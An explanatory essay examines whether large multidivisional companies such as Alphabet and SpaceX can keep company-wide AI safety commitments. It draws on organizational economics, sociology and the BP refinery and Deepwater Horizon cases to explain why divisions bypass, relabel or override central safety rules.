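# Whether large multidivisional companies can keep coherent safety commitments on AI

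## What does it mean for a safety commitment to bind a whole company?

A multidivisional company is split into units that have their own managers, products and profit targets. One headquarters, made up of the chief executive, the board and central staff, sets rules for all of them. Several of the firms that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are multidivisional, because they also run search engines, cloud services, social networks, shops or rocket businesses. Most of them have made safety commitments since 2023, meaning public promises about how they will test, restrict or report on their AI systems.

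In a large multidivisional company, headquarters or a central research lab usually makes the safety commitment, but product teams inside the divisions build the chatbots and shopping assistants and decide when to launch them. Those teams have their own launch dates and revenue targets. Specialized labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have product teams, but these companies do little besides build and sell AI models, so the people who make the commitment are closer to the people who decide on launches.

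### Alphabet and its neighbors

Alphabet, the parent of Google, is a good example of a multidivisional company. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with American regulators, Alphabet calls itself "a collection of businesses" and says its structure is meant to help each of them prosper through "strong leaders and independence". Google is by far the largest of these businesses and has two divisions. Google Services holds Search, YouTube, Android, Gmail and the Gemini chatbot, while Google Cloud rents computing power and AI models to other firms. Alphabet groups its remaining businesses under the heading Other Bets, including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new drugs. The Other Bets operate as independent companies, and some have their own boards and outside investors.

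Google DeepMind, the lab behind the Gemini models, fits none of these categories. In March 2026, Alphabet's finance chief described it as the research foundation for all of Alphabet, from Search and YouTube to Waymo and Isomorphic. Consistent with this, the parent company records the cost of developing general AI models at its own level and charges it to no division, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. All fifteen Google products with more than half a billion users run on Gemini, and each has managers who are responsible for its growth.

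Microsoft (Windows, Office, a cloud service, LinkedIn), Amazon (an online store and a cloud service) and Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp) have comparable structures, as do the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. The newest case is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which merged in February 2026 with the holding company that owned the social network X and the AI startup xAI. *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the deal as a rescue. The AI unit became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The unit signed its best-known safety promise before the merger, when it was still called xAI.

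### Three layers of promise

The oldest commitments are the eight voluntary ones that the Biden administration secured in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

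The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the terms. Signatories agreed to red-team their own models (attack them to find dangerous behavior), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish each major model's abilities and limits, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The last two commitments are to research harms to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

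Where the White House's voluntary AI commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang and colleagues note that in September 2023 the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model. Under either version, a division that launches a new product on last year's model has few obligations.

Next, in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen. MLex (2025) reported four more signatories the following February: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

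AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI policy documents, contains stricter promises. Each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, check its models against them, and decide in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It must also assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to keeping the promise. That clause and a looser White House pledge about "empowering trust and safety teams" come closest to addressing how a company is run internally, but neither text names anyone who must have the power to halt a launch.

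The Seoul signatories also committed to publishing their own frontier safety frameworks, which form the third layer. A framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Typically, the company picks a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, defines the level at which it would become dangerous, and tests each new model for that level. If a model reaches it, the company tightens security and adds safeguards before release. If those fall short, many frameworks require a halt. The company often reports the test results in a model card, a document published with the model that describes how the company tested it and what risks it found.

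METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so these commitments are no longer wholly voluntary.

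| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Signed as Google | Signed as Google / Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | Signed as xAI, before the merger | xAI's |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| Tencent | No | No | No |

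DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul text, in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds strong similarities between these commitments and the international efforts.

The table lists Google as a signatory, but not its parent, Alphabet. On a literal reading, Alphabet's other subsidiaries, such as Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, made no commitments at Seoul. Similarly, xAI signed two years before SpaceX became its parent. This may matter less than it seems, since the Seoul text covers only "highly capable general-purpose" systems, and Waymo's driving software is probably not one. But it shows that a commitment the public attributes to a whole company can, on paper, apply to only one part of it.

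Another difficulty is that all three layers are mainly about models, while divisions launch products. Even if the central lab tests a model properly, the results may not hold for every product built on it. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider the context in which they deploy a model as well as what the model can do, and the White House terms mention the effects of tool use. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be less so once a product team has connected it to a user's email and bank account. The lab cannot fully test for that in advance, so the promise has to apply to the product team as well.

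### Three tests of a binding promise

The first question about a company-wide safety commitment is whether it applies to a given unit and product. On Alphabet's November 12 investor call (Alphabet, 2026), David Bledin, the vice president in charge of responsible AI, described Responsible AI at Scale (RAISE), a process that every AI-enabled commercial launch at Google must go through. The risk assessment is built into the software that teams already use for launches, and a team can pass the final gate only after it has met and documented its requirements. If RAISE works as Bledin described, its coverage is broad, but he spoke of "all business units" and then of "Google surfaces", so it is unclear whether it covers Waymo and Isomorphic.

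A company-wide rule still needs someone to enforce it. Stop authority is the power to block or delay a launch without the consent of the division that wants it. Safety reviewers who can only advise do not have it, however early the product team consults them. At Google, by Bledin's account, product owners are "directly accountable for their launches" and own the risks as well as the revenue. If a launch still carries a high-severity risk after the team has done what it can, the team cannot proceed alone, and a group of senior executives called the Trust & Compliance Committee decides. Stop authority is thus reserved for the most serious cases. For other launches, the product owner decides, provided the team has cleared the RAISE gate. Much therefore depends on who rates a risk as high-severity, and Bledin did not say who does.

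The hardest test is whether the company followed the rule when doing so meant missing a launch date, dropping a feature or turning away a customer. A division with nothing ready to ship can keep any promise without giving anything up, so an observer can learn almost nothing from its good record. Sociologists call a formal policy "decoupled" when it has little effect on daily practice. A decoupled policy can do well on coverage and on stop authority, since both depend on what is written in the documents, and fail only when following it would lose the company money.

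### Four ways to fail

Imagine a conglomerate whose headquarters has promised that no AI product will launch before a central safety team has tested it.

A coverage gap is a failure involving a unit or product that the policy never covered. For example, a conglomerate might buy a toy maker and put a talking doll on sale untested because the policy lists only the search and cloud divisions.

A bypass occurs when a unit covered by the policy goes ahead without the required review. For example, a search division that is a week behind a rival might launch its new assistant and schedule the safety test for the following month.

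Relabeling means describing a product so that the rule appears not to apply. For example, a cloud division might offer an untested model to ten thousand customers and call it an "experimental preview".

An override is a decision by top management to set aside the advice of its own safety staff. For example, the safety team might test a model and advise against releasing it, but the chief executive releases it anyway.

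Real cases will not always fit these categories neatly. Relabeling is especially hard for outsiders to identify, because a limited preview can be a real precaution. Google sends its riskier releases to trusted testers before the general public, and Bledin presented this as a safety measure. Whether a "preview" is a precaution or a way around a commitment depends on how many people get access and what the company tested beforehand, and outsiders can't learn either from the label.

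An override differs from the other three failures because headquarters knows about it and makes the decision. In a coverage gap, a bypass or a relabeling, one part of the company departs from what the whole company promised, and headquarters may not even know. When headquarters overrides the safety team, every division follows its decision, so in that sense the company is coherent. The company may not even have broken its word. If the published framework gives the chief executive the final say, a launch against the safety team's advice can comply with every line of it. But the public thought the company had promised that the safety team's findings would govern the launch.

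These failures need different remedies. A stronger headquarters, with one launch gate and one set of rules, should reduce gaps and bypasses and make relabeling harder to get away with. But it does nothing to prevent overrides and may make them easier, because it concentrates decisions among the people who can overrule the safety staff. Protection against overrides has to come from a body the chief executive does not control, such as an independent board committee or a regulator.

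### What outsiders can see

Almost all evidence on these questions comes from what companies publish, what employees leak, and what courts and regulators force companies to disclose. None of it is a representative sample of what happens inside them.

Leaks and lawsuits reveal more failures than successes. When a safety reviewer finds a problem and the product team fixes it before launch, nobody calls a reporter or sues. A skipped review that happened to hurt no one may also stay hidden, so the visible failures are mostly those that ended badly or made an employee angry enough to talk. Leaks also distort comparisons between companies, since a firm with talkative staff will look worse than an equally careless one with loyal staff. Published documents have the opposite bias, because the company chooses what goes in them.

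Even careful researchers have to rely on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues graded the White House signatories using only the companies' own disclosures, and they warn that a company may keep a promise without publishing proof. Sometimes it has a good reason not to publish, such as when the details would show how it protects model weights from theft. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the promises. The Seoul signatories agreed to be transparent about how they carry out theirs, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

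On the November call, Alphabet's own investor relations staff asked Bledin who can delay a rollout over a safety objection and how often that happens. He answered that delays over unresolved disputes are "pretty rare" because reviewers and product teams work problems out along the way. That may well be true, but delays would also be rare if product teams nearly always got their way. To tell which is the case, an outsider would need to know how many launches reached the committee and how many were changed or refused after review, but Bledin gave neither figure.

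## Why would a division depart from a promise made by headquarters?

Companies set up divisions because their top managers could no longer keep up with the business. The historian Alfred Chandler described this in *Strategy and Structure* (1962), mostly through Du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears, Roebuck. Du Pont had made explosives, with one department for manufacturing and another for sales. By the end of the First World War it also made paints and dyes, and its senior executives were settling daily disputes about products they barely knew. They eventually gave each product line its own division, with its own factories and salespeople, and left long-range planning and the allocation of money to a general office at the top.

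The economist Oliver Williamson turned this history into a theory in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). In it, headquarters acts like an investor inside the firm. It compares the divisions' profits, audits them and moves capital to the ones that use it best, while division managers run operations. Williamson thought the arrangement would deteriorate if headquarters became heavily involved in operating decisions, because it would be less clear who was responsible for results. Setting a launch date is an operating decision, so by his standard a central safety team that delays a launch is doing what headquarters should mostly avoid, and a division manager who complains about it has a reasonable argument.

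Headquarters gives up detailed knowledge and day-to-day control in exchange for managers who care a great deal about their own results. A company-wide safety commitment requires headquarters to take back some of that control.

### What a launch bonus does

Suppose headquarters wants a product manager to launch products and also to make them safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what bonuses do to an employee with two such tasks. Their examples are schoolteachers and building contractors, but the algebra carries over. In simplified notation, the manager's pay is

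w = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here a is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are her measured results on launches and on safety, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates the company pays for each. Each result equals the effort she puts in, t₁ or t₂, plus random noise. Effort on the two tasks is interchangeable in cost: an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so her personal cost C depends only on the total. On average she ends up with

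a + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

minus an allowance for the risk of uncertain pay, which does not depend on how she divides her time.

If she moves one hour from safety to launches, her total hours stay the same, so C does too, and her pay changes by b₁ − b₂. If launches pay even slightly better, she keeps gaining by moving hours until she spends none on safety (t₂ = 0). She will work on both tasks only if b₁ = b₂.

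Launches are easy to count, but successful safety work mostly shows up as harm that did not happen, which is very hard to credit to anyone. If headquarters has no usable measure of safety, b₂ is zero. If the company still wants any safety work from this manager, b₁ must also be zero, which leaves her with a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and do not mind how they divide it among tasks, so a salaried manager will test her product if her boss asks her to.

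"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) proves that a flat salary is best, but the proof assumes that the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task. A company may not see safety testing as essential in this way, since an untested chatbot can still attract subscribers. It might make more money by paying large launch bonuses and getting no safety effort at all, and that pay plan would contradict its public promise.

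The all-or-nothing result also weakens if the two kinds of work overlap. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula for the best launch bonus when the company cannot measure safety:

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of a little more launch work and a little more safety work. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes more burdensome for the manager, r is her dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in measuring launches. C₁₂ is the most important term here. When it is positive, launch work makes safety work more burdensome, and the best bonus shrinks as safety becomes more valuable. When it is negative, the tasks help each other and the bonus should be larger. For example, an AI team that builds good tools for finding errors in its model can use them both to ship sooner and to catch dangerous behavior. But waiting a month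 for outside testers only delays the launch.

Headquarters could instead pay for a measurable proxy for safety, such as the share of required tests a product passes. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide exam to improve her performance rating. A product team paid for passing a known set of tests is similarly tempted to train its model on them.

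The model's other remedy is for the company to assign the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person and the easiest to another, then give strong incentives only to the second. This is an argument for safety staff whose pay doesn't depend on launches. The remedy works less well when the company can't separate the tasks. A separate team can run the tests, but the product team still decides how much access an assistant gets to a user's files, and it makes hundreds of such choices before any tester sees the product.

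Firms can also use rules instead of incentive pay to direct employees. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees who do private business on company time, a firm should forbid more activities when it has trouble measuring the main job. They regard bureaucratic rigidity as a sensible response to poor measurement, and a compulsory launch review is one example of such rigidity. But in their model, the stronger the rewards, the more freedom employees should have. A company that pays its divisions for growth and then adds a safety review is combining strong rewards with tight rules, so its managers will probably resist the review.

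Ordinary business provides some evidence for the theory. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus would draw the managers' attention away from assets that are important but hard to value. However, this evidence is about restaurant pay, and the managers were not deciding whether to skip a safety test on a new technology.

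### Who pays for an accident

A division may also depart from a promise because it would bear only part of the cost if something went wrong. In a hypothetical case, launching a product early would earn a division an extra $30 million but carry a 5% chance of an accident that costs the firm $1 billion. The division would bear a fifth of that loss, and the rest would fall on the parent company and other divisions through legal settlements and lost customers.

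| | Division | Whole firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching early | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected loss | 5% of $200 million = $10 million | 5% of $1 billion = $50 million |
| Expected result | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $20 million |

The division manager can do this calculation correctly, act on it and still make the company worse off. Headquarters could charge the division for more of the damage, but with these numbers it would have to charge more than 60% to make the early launch unprofitable for the division. The charge would also fall on the division's accounts rather than on its managers, who can lose a bonus or a job but cannot repay hundreds of millions of dollars, and who may have left by the time the accident happens.

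The example also shows why people inside a company can disagree for so long. The firm loses on average if the chance of an accident is above 3%, but the division loses only if it is above 15%, so their interests conflict between those figures. Nobody can measure the risk of a new AI product that precisely, so this conflict of interest can look like a dispute over facts. A chief executive who puts the risk at 2% will think the launch is worth $10 million to the firm, and may overrule safety staff who put it at 5%. Better cost-sharing between divisions would not prevent this kind of override. Neither the firm's calculation nor the division's includes harm to people outside the company, unless a court or an angry public makes the company pay for it.

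### Who really decides

The authority to stop a launch may have little effect if the person who holds it doesn't understand what she is approving. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss learns enough to judge a project with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks what she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because overruling him blindly might be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. If a central reviewer must approve every launch but properly understands only one in five, and the product team understands its own product nine times in ten, the team effectively decides 72% of the time.

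Several things raise that share, and AI companies have most of them. A boss with many subordinates has less time for each. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm will overload its bosses on purpose, since a subordinate who expects interference has less reason to investigate projects of his own. Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week of investigation takes up more of its useful life, so the boss looks at the product briefly and approves it. This is discouraging for the AI industry, where a new model can replace its predecessor within months.

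A subordinate whose interests differ enough from his boss's may also withhold what he knows, because telling her more makes it easier for her to overrule him. Giving a safety office the power to block launches could therefore leave it with worse information than it had when it could only advise, and would give product teams a reason to describe a launch as low-risk. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, whoever rates the severity of a launch's risks at Google has much of the real authority.

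But this model is about finding good projects, where the boss wants initiative from her staff. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking simply produces better behavior. Some safety commitments are of this kind. A reviewer can verify compliance with "Run these tests before release" without knowing the product well, because the instruction leaves little to interpret. But "Do not release a model whose risks are intolerable" requires judgment about a particular product, and the people with the most relevant knowledge usually work in the division.

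### When central control costs more than it gains

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) considers a boss who can either delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate or ask him for information and decide herself. If she decides, he slants what he tells her. Dessein found that she usually loses more from the slanted information than she would from letting him decide, unless their interests are far apart. Keeping a veto over his decision also tends to make her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

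This finding weakens the case for relying on stop authority, but it is contested. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that it does not hold in a reasonable model of how a veto works. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, point out that it also depends on the boss knowing exactly how biased her subordinate is. If she is unsure, central control can be the better choice.

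A laboratory experiment tested a third option, in which the manager delegates but rules out some choices. The worker knows which of four situations has occurred. In three of them he and the manager want the same project, and in the fourth they want opposite ones. With the experiment's payoffs, the manager should leave all three projects open if the chance of conflict is 30% or less. Between 30% and about 48%, she should rule out the project the worker would choose when their interests conflict, and above that she should dictate the project herself. Participants tightened restrictions when interests were less aligned. Workers who could only advise also told their managers more than the standard (pure-strategy) predictions implied, so central control may lose less information than Dessein's analysis suggests. A frontier safety framework resembles the middle option, since it forbids certain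 launches and leaves the rest to the product teams.

A company with several divisions has a further problem, because one division's decision affects the others. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, give the first of two divisions a profit of

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

and the second a matching one. K₁ is the most the division could earn, d₁ and d₂ are the two divisions' decisions, and θ₁ stands for local conditions that only the first manager can see. The division loses money when its decision does not suit those conditions and when the two decisions are out of step, and δ is the importance of staying in step. Each manager gives weight λ to his own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ he cares about both equally, and at λ = 1 only about his own.

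Alonso and colleagues show that central control works better only when coordination matters and managers are strongly biased toward their own divisions. If λ is below 17/28, or roughly 0.61, decentralization works better however important coordination is. When headquarters decides, managers exaggerate how unusual their conditions are because they expect it to impose a compromise, and they exaggerate more as coordination becomes more important. When managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them franker with each other. For managers with λ = 0.75, the formulas imply that when δ = 1, about 7% of the variation in local conditions is lost in communication with headquarters and 12% in communication between divisions. When δ = 10, both figures are about 10%, so headquarters has lost most of its advantage in information.

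General Motors seems to be an example of how pay can set a division's interests against the corporation's. Before 1918, its division managers had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, whatever the corporation earned, so some could gain by acting against the corporation's interests. The company later tied bonuses partly to corporate profit and set up committees where managers exchanged information, without taking away their authority. In the 1990s, BP's exploration arm did something similar with almost 50 semi-autonomous units. Managers who produced excellent results but rarely helped other units could stay, but their careers tended to stall. BP is a less reassuring example for safety, given the Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

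I would not read this model as a case against central safety rules, because neither its subject nor its assumptions support that reading. The model assumes that headquarters wants only what is best for the whole company and never overrules anyone to meet a launch date.

A safety standard is also usually a minimum, so a division that tests more than another does it no harm, whereas in the model any mismatch is harmful. When one division can act first and leave the other to adjust, central control works better for any degree of bias once coordination is important enough. AI launches often fit this case, because the division that ships first commits the whole company and the others have to adjust.

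### Warnings that stay where they are

In the economic models, people withhold information because they gain by it, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that warnings can fail to reach decision-makers without any such motive. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice after a long call with NASA staff, and the senior officials who made the final decision never heard about it.

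Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed the rules. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, analyzed it, and, flight by flight, come to accept the risk. She called the wider problem "structural secrecy." Specialists work in separate units, and each level of review condenses what it passes up, so the people at the top see conclusions without the doubts behind them. In an AI company, a tester's worry about one odd result could become a line in a team report and then a green box on an executive's slide, without anyone lying. Giving executives more authority to stop work would not help much if the doubts never reach them.

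### Promises made for an audience

The explanations so far assume that headquarters wants its promise kept. John Meyer and Brian Rowan dropped that assumption in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that these structures can interfere with the work. The organization then keeps the structure for show but separates it from daily practice, which they called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. On this view, a company might publish a safety framework to satisfy governments and customers, and have little wish to find out whether its product teams follow it.

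Karl Weick described a milder condition a year earlier in *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems* (1976). The parts of a school respond to one another but keep a good deal of independence. Weick saw advantages in this, including that each part can adapt to its own circumstances and that a breakdown in one need not spread. The second advantage is weaker in a company whose products all run on the same AI model, because a flaw in the model reaches every product at once, even though the managers may be loosely coupled.

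Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, some departures were intentional and others arose without being planned. An outsider who finds a division ignoring a safety commitment therefore cannot assume that headquarters planned it.

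In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish the familiar policy-practice decoupling from means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a policy faithfully but it fails to achieve its purpose. For instance, a division may test a chatbot thoroughly but miss the danger of tools that a customer connects later. Reducing one kind of decoupling can increase the other. A detailed checklist is easy to enforce across twenty divisions, but it will fit some products badly, and teams that must complete it have less time to look for risks it omits.

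### Why a large firm might do better

A multidivisional company also has reasons a small one lacks to keep its promises. If its divisions share a name, an accident in one can drive customers away from the rest. A badly behaved chatbot might lose a company cloud contracts and advertising, so headquarters has more at stake than the chatbot's own revenue. Aghion and Tirole note that firms have traditionally kept decisions that affect their image, such as advertising, under central control, while leaving manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. Safety commitments also affect a company's image, so arguably they should be under central control too.

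Large firms can also spread the cost of specialists across many products. A testing team that costs $20 million a year is a heavy burden for a company with one product, but comes to $400,000 per product for a company with fifty. A firm with several profitable businesses can also survive a late launch, while a startup that needs new funding by the summer may not be able to wait. If an accident of any size would bankrupt the startup, it also has less reason to worry about how large the accident is.

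These are good arguments, but the shared brand mainly gives headquarters a motive to keep the promise. In the accident example, most of the $1 billion loss could be damage to the brand, and the division would still come out ahead by launching early. Each division can gain by risking a reputation that all of them share. The brand also protects best against failures that the public notices. A company that fears embarrassment will work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting people, and perhaps less hard to prevent a dangerous capability that few customers would ever see. It can even protect its brand by selling a risky product under another name.

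### What would tell these explanations apart

Most of these theories predict that some divisions will break some promises, so a broken promise alone doesn't favor any one of them. The effects of different remedies are better evidence. If bonuses are the cause, bypasses and relabeling should become rarer when a company stops paying product managers for launches, without changing its review process. If overloaded reviewers are the cause, that change would do little, but hiring more reviewers or allowing more time would do a lot. Failures should then also cluster in rushed launches and unfamiliar products, rather than wherever bonuses are largest.

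If Vaughan's explanation is right, investigators would instead find the required forms complete and the warning in a lower-level document, softened each time someone summarized it. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a company should comply best where outsiders can check and should collect few figures on its own compliance. Private audits that lead headquarters to cancel profitable launches would be hard to reconcile with their account. Under means-ends decoupling, products that went through the full review would cause about as much harm as similar products that skipped the review.

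If the brand argument is right, products carrying the company's main name would have better safety records than those it sells under other names, though a fair comparison would need to account for how many people use each. Large firms would also do better than small ones mainly on risks customers can see.

In 2008, Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study of their predictions, and proposed looking for a new technology that suddenly gave divisions more reason to coordinate. They predicted that firms whose managers were most biased toward their own divisions would then be the most likely to centralize. A single AI model underneath search, email and cloud services looks like such a technology, so AI companies may now provide a natural test. Researchers would need to know how each company pays its division managers, including how much of that pay depends on the whole firm's results.

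## How have company-wide safety rules fared in other industries?

BP, General Motors and Boeing all had company-wide safety rules before the failures that damaged their reputations. Investigators then obtained internal documents and interviews that outsiders almost never get, so these cases are much better documented than any at an AI company so far. Three statistical studies help check whether the same pressures exist in firms that never had a famous disaster.

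### BP's refineries

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and vapor from the liquid ignited. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All of the dead were contractors working in or near office trailers, which BP had put as close as 121 feet to the vent that released the liquid.

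BP's central safety policy dated from 1997 and listed 91 mandatory expectations. Headquarters in London wrote them, but the head of each business unit was responsible for carrying them out. In 2001 headquarters added a standard for preventing catastrophic leaks. Managers at Texas City compared it with their existing program and decided they did not need to change anything.

The refinery also had its own, more specific rule. Before a startup, managers had to sign a checklist confirming that all nonessential people had left the area. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that nobody carried out any of the steps for this startup. This was a clear bypass of the rule, and following it would probably have saved most of the people who died.

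Executives in London knew a good deal about the state of the refinery. In 2002 a new site director found its equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which he shared with them. The study found more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and warned of a major accident. The vice president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state. That October, however, he told the heads of the refineries that the business was in a financial "crisis mode", and a manager at Texas City responded with cuts that included training courses.

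The regular reports to the chief executive were much less alarming. Each refinery was supposed to report to him directly once a year, but the reports went to the refining vice president's staff, who combined them, and other managers then condensed the result again. The 2004 version praised "real advancements" in safety performance and left out three major incidents that killed three people at Texas City that year. This closely resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described at NASA, though at BP some executives had also seen the bad news in its original form.

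BP's headquarters could enforce a rule when it wanted to. In 1999 the chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% within three years, and the head of refining made clear that this was an order. Texas City's fixed costs fell by 23% in the first year. The head of another refinery thought the target was unsafe after a decade of cuts and refused to carry it out in full. In that case, a division's independence protected safety against headquarters, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory of divisional incentives.

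The bonus plan at BP's Texas City refinery reinforced the cost target. Cost categories counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which mostly captures falls, cuts and similar accidents to individual workers. That rate was very low, so BP took it as a sign that the refinery was safe, while the condition of the pipes and alarms got worse. The refinery's specialists tracked overdue inspections and valve tests, but those figures did not affect bonuses.

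*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) puts safety's share of bonuses higher, at about 30%. It describes BP in 2006, so the company may have raised the share after the explosion. At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP had set up the panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine all five of its American refineries.

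The two inquiries differ on how much blame belongs with BP's group executives. The Chemical Safety Board found that their cost-cutting and production pressure had impaired safety at Texas City. The Baker panel lacked the evidence to say whether BP ever deliberately withheld money from safety, and its charter barred it from assigning blame. Both thought BP had delegated too much. The Baker panel described the group's standards as "more like principles than specific guidelines", and found that the safety data reaching the level above the refineries no longer showed how any one refinery was doing.

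But the panel also criticized corporate managers for imposing so many well-meant initiatives that they overloaded refinery staff, which may have made the plants less safe. Amoco owned Texas City until it merged with BP in 1999. It had a strong central safety group, which BP broke up after the merger, but most of the long decline in maintenance spending happened under Amoco. Evidently, a central safety staff that doesn't control the maintenance budget can fail to keep a plant from deteriorating.

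### Why the drillers did not learn from the refiners

BP announced in January 2007 that it would implement the panel's recommendations, Reliable Plant reported. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to do more, including adding a board member with expertise in preventing major accidents. But the panel had looked only at refineries, and drilling belonged to a separate segment with its own chief executive.

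On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. BP and Transocean managers were visiting the rig that day, in part to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. BP had taken false comfort from a similar injury measure at Texas City.

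*Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, found that engineers seriously reviewed a well's original design and that later design changes went through a formal process. Changes to the drilling procedure in the last days and weeks usually went through neither. At this well, the crew was following a sealing plan that BP's engineers had revised repeatedly in the final week. In the terms used for AI companies, BP's rules had a coverage gap when schedule pressure was greatest.

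Ownership of the rig may have created another gap. BP had introduced a company-wide operating system after Texas City. Shareholders later alleged in court that the system did not apply to rigs owned by contractors, although BP had told investors it would cover all operations.

BP had failed to pass on a lesson before. In 2000 its refinery at Grangemouth, Scotland, had a large fire and two other serious incidents. The chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them, and British investigators blamed decentralized management for the lack of a consistent strategy on major accidents. In 2004 three BP engineers published an article on the lessons. They warned that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. One of the engineers ran process safety at Texas City, so he knew the lessons a year before the explosion there, but he did not set the refinery's budget or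 bonuses.

After the spill, BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, created a central Safety and Operational Risk function. Its specialists worked inside the divisions and had authority to intervene in technical work, but they reported to the function's own head, who reported to Dudley. Dudley also made safety the only basis for bonuses in the last quarter of 2010.

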